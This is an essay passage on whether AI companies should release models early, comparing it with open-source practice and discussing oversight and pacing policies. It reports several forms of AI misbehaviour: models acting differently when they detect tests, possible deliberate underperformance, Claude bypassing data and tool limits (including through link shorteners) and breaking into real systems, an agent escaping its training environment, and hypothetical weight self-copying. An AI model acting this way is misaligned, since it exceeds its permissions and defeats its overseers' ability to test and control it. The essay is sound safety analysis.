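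But rivals also learn from a release what is possible and what customers will pay for. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" that greatly increased spending on AI, and noted that competitors can learn by studying a released model. If so, a strategy meant to give society time may use up some of that time. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change course. Wanting to slow down may not be enough once a race has begun. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in September 2026 while METR was measuring the acceleration inside his company.

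OpenAI's best answer is that the time the public has to prepare matters as well as the total time. Suppose that without public releases, developers would take fifteen years to reach some dangerous level of AI, and the public would learn of it only in the last year. With releases, extra investment cuts this to eight years, but the public sees every step. Society gets eight years to adapt instead of one, while safety researchers lose seven years but get better models to study along the way. Which outcome is better depends on whether social preparation or technical safety is the harder problem. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be measured because nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT.

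The premise that people adapt *only* through exposure is also too strong. Governments can prepare for a capability they have read about, if the information is good enough. METR's assessment gave the public some warning about Anthropic's progress without anyone releasing a model. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence outsiders could see, which limits this approach.

### Whether the public agreed to be testers

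The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), compared OpenAI to a drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems and promises to learn from its customers. Regulators would not allow this, because a drug company must first test its product on volunteers who have given informed consent and prove that it is safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, was harsher, telling Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

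OpenAI did withdraw the GPT-4o update, so Mizrahi goes too far when he says that repeated release does nothing to address safety problems. A defender can also point out that people choose to use ChatGPT, and that a general-purpose model has far more uses than any trial could cover. Drug regulators face a smaller version of this problem, so they keep studying a medicine after approval. This supports watching a model closely after release, but there is still a case for testing it on volunteers beforehand.

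People who choose to use ChatGPT also give weaker consent than Raymond's testers did. Those testers knowingly chose an unstable version, and cautious users could stay on a stable one. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the default model for everyone without announcing it in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A volunteer phase and a stable alternative would answer much of this objection and slow releases only modestly. Neither would help people who never use the product, such as the target of a fraud that someone wrote with it. They can't opt out, so their protection has to come from law or the developer's restraint.

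## Where frontier AI differs from ordinary software

Raymond assumes that testers can read the source code, that a fix removes the fault, and that a bad release does little lasting harm. These assumptions are much less likely to hold for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Unlike Raymond's mail program, a frontier model could also harm other people before its release.

### Finding and repairing a fault

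Users of an AI model can report a strange answer but can't trace its cause, and the developer can't simply look it up either. The developer has the weights, but billions of them produce each answer together, so there is no faulty line to find. In Raymond's account, good bug reports depend on readable source code, which even the developer of an AI model doesn't have.

Developers usually repair a model by training it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This may remove the cause of a fault, or it may only teach the model to avoid answers that raters recognize as bad. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) compares RLHF to a software executive who pays programmers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can earn the bonus by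 making the program fail silently.

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in a trial and raters notice 80 of them. If retraining corrects those 80, 20 harmful answers remain. If it corrects only 40 and makes the other 40 harmful in ways that raters miss, 60 remain. When the trial is repeated, the raters notice no harmful answers in either case, so the developer can't tell from their ratings which of the two happened.

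Wentworth offers an argument without an experiment, and his own example shows that programmers can hide faults in ordinary software too. But anyone who suspects a hidden fault can read the source code to check. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks people exaggerate this contrast. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he points out that after decades of additions, Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, yet people still use and improve it. He is right that developers can shape a system they only partly understand. The comparison is less reassuring about rare faults, since researchers keep finding security holes in Windows.

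OpenAI has a better reply, which is that a company can stop a fault without understanding it. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can restore the previous version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. Publishers of installed software can't do this. After Heartbleed, for example, the operators of each affected server had to install the fix themselves. Being able to withdraw a model quickly makes up for much of the developer's ignorance about causes, as long as somebody notices the fault before it does serious harm.

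A company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and keeping the weights private makes recall only partly effective. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that taking a model offline stops customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company has them.

### Faults that disappear during tests

Linus's law also assumes that a bug affects testers and other users alike, as a crash caused by a small "f" does. But an AI model may detect signs of a test and behave differently, in which case extra testers may all see the same good behaviour. Upstox reported that Anthropic found its model Claude Opus 4.6 tended to follow safety rules more closely when it suspected it was being tested.

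Running more tests helps little when a model recognizes most of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes no tests, 10,000 test conversations will produce about ten failures. If it recognizes 99% of them, only 100 are informative, and the chance of seeing even one failure is about 10%. Doubling the number of tests raises that chance to 18%. Making the original 10,000 realistic enough that the model recognizes only 90% of them raises it to 63%.

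This is partly an argument for releasing models, because customers' conversations are real and don't have to be made to look real. Anthropic replied similarly that it had also studied Opus 4.6 in pilot deployments and with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that it did not think the model's awareness of tests was hiding important problems. That is reasonable for faults that turn up in everyday use, but less reassuring about a model that would behave well until it had a real chance of getting away with something, because that chance might never come up in millions of ordinary conversations.

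In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize AI companies' safety policies for treating measured ability as actual ability. A test shows only the least that a model can do, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on it. They were writing about the policies in force in early 2025, but the point applies to any test that a model can recognize.

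### Failures that leave nobody to learn from them

Raymond could recommend frequent releases because his failures did little harm. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the opposite case. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. Trial and error can't manage such risks because nobody would be able to recover from the catastrophe and do better next time. Bostrom therefore concluded that people have to foresee these risks and act in advance, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. His argument applies to any existential risk, but it doesn't establish whether a particular AI system poses one.

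Wentworth applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks humanity will probably survive if people can see problems and keep correcting them, so most of the danger lies in cases where this process breaks down. A sudden leap in capability or a deceptive model could break it, but he is more interested in simpler failures. In one example, a model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design can be turned into a bomb, and by the time someone realizes it can, the plans have spread across the Internet. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that took decades to become clear, a delay that more testers would not have shortened much.

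Wentworth's division is too simple, because correction can work for some problems and fail for others, and researchers can sometimes make a hidden problem visible. Trying to solve problems by reasoning alone also has a poor record. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replies to him that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors when nobody checks them against the world. If the steps are independent, an argument with 20 steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout.

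In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the first attempt with an AI system able to overpower humanity has to succeed. They can accept that earlier systems teach us something. But in a supplement quoted in the discussion under Barak's review, they argue that the system that has to work sees a realistic way to kill everyone, unlike the system people can safely test. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when engineers get a space probe right on the first try, they do it with solid theories that AI researchers lack.

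Barak answers that a single moment when everything changes is unlikely. AI abilities have grown continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects failures to grow larger over time, giving developers many chances to learn. Disaster could come without warning only if generation after generation of models hid bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

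One reply under his review accepts that progress is gradual but says that people still pass at some point from failures they can study to failures that kill them, and that safety methods have to keep working after that point. Another reply suggests that models might be able to hide their intentions reliably at a much lower level of ability than they would need to take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the weaker models, which might differ in important ways from the ones that escape detection.

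The two sides rely on different assumptions about how lessons carry over from one model to the next. Barak's case depends on bad tendencies appearing while models are still poor at hiding them, on developers then removing the causes, and on their methods also working on stronger models. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that a real chance of winning changes a model's behaviour enough to make earlier good behaviour a poor guide. Researchers can test part of Barak's case now by checking whether a repair that works on one model also works on its successor. If repairs kept carrying over, that would justify more confidence in the next ordinary step, but much less in the step at which a model could first win, because no earlier model would have faced that choice.

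Withholding models doesn't remove that step and can make later ones larger. If a company keeps three generations private and then releases the fourth, the public gets four generations of change at once. This is a good argument against assuming that delay is safe, but it depends on people learning something from each generation that helps with the next.

### Harm before release

An unreleased version of fetchmail affected no one but its developer, and a car being crash-tested in private doesn't endanger the public. METR argues that powerful AI can do harm before release because of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. Thieves can steal the model, and employees can misuse it. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. Tests just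 before release come too late to prevent any of this, so METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use.

METR wrote this in January 2025, when its examples were mostly hypothetical. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes real cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

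Anthropic considered an earlier set of incidents more serious. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The instructions had described a simulation without Internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one of the models was an internal research model. These cases support METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders before its release. They are weaker evidence of misalignment, because the instructions had led Claude to believe that the targets weren't real.

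The four break-ins also show how long an internal fault can go unnoticed. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few outsiders could have helped, because they had no access to the transcripts.

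A defender of iterative deployment can treat internal use as its first stage, in which staff find faults before millions of customers do. This is sensible as long as the company watches its models closely and protects outsiders, but it gives the public no experience of the model. METR uses image generators as an example. People who don't know that a model can produce convincing fake photographs are easier to fool than people who know to be suspicious of them.

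### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) uses this to argue for faster releases. It assumes that AI models will increasingly do the research that produces their successors. If a company lets a misaligned model take over that research, the model can shape its successor, and a safety check before the next public release may come too late. Delaying public release therefore does not remove the most important danger, and it leaves outsiders further behind the company's internal models.

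Earlier release would give outside safety researchers better models to study and keep the most powerful tools from being limited to a small group. The essay's main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company began using internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released to the public four months later. The essay concludes that companies shouldn't delay public releases unless they also slow down development and internal use.

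The case for early release depends heavily on the kind of harm. For misuse by criminals or terrorists, the essay accepts that delay probably helps in the short term. It argues that biological weapons may favour the attacker more than cyberattacks do, but that a model's refusal to help with them hinders defenders less. The biggest risk of early release it identifies is that rivals could use the new model to speed up their own AI research, which would leave everyone less time. The essay offers only a guess that the benefits outweigh this risk. Delaying a release to build a missing safeguard is much easier to justify than delaying it while using the model to build the next one.

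### How developers now qualify the idea

AI companies increasingly combine releases with restrictions. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that certain customers could use the model but the general public could not. Giving trusted users access first lets a company see how a model performs in real work before hostile users can reach it. But trusted users are unlikely to reveal what a criminal would try, and there are too few of them for society to adapt. Anthropic was also using the model heavily for its own coding, so the restriction did little to reduce the risks of internal deployment.

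On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Under the proposal, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment.

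This is a real change from learning mainly through release, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before the next step. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the principle, but it is fair about the limit, since nobody has set one.

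In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a closely related plan, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares it to waiting until a car is near a cliff before braking. OpenAI's version partly avoids this objection if its thresholds apply to development as well as release. His other objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so under commercial pressure the auditors' approval could become a formality.

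Anthropic has adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called that delay very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

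In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei has suggested that the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't wait that long unless its rivals do too.

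The wait could still be a useful checkpoint if the company uses it to look for faults and is prepared to extend it. Two weeks would have been enough to notice the flattery in GPT-4o, but not the January break-in, which took Anthropic about seven months to find. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will get its rivals to meet the same standard. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that this standard is "still woefully inadequate" and that the company also pushes its rivals to race faster.

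In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky suggests applying "release early" to safety policies that take the form "if a model can do this, then we will add that safeguard". He wants companies to publish rough versions, try them out and keep revising them, because thorough risk management could take decades to develop and AI companies aren't waiting for it. He admits that governments would find this harder, since every change to a law can start a new political fight. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

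A written policy suits Raymond's method better than a model does, because anyone can read the policy, point to a weak sentence and suggest a better one. But the company decides which changes to accept, and a revision can remove a safeguard. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, although it still promised to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. Karnofsky proposes that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they left open. Critics would also have to check what each revision removes.
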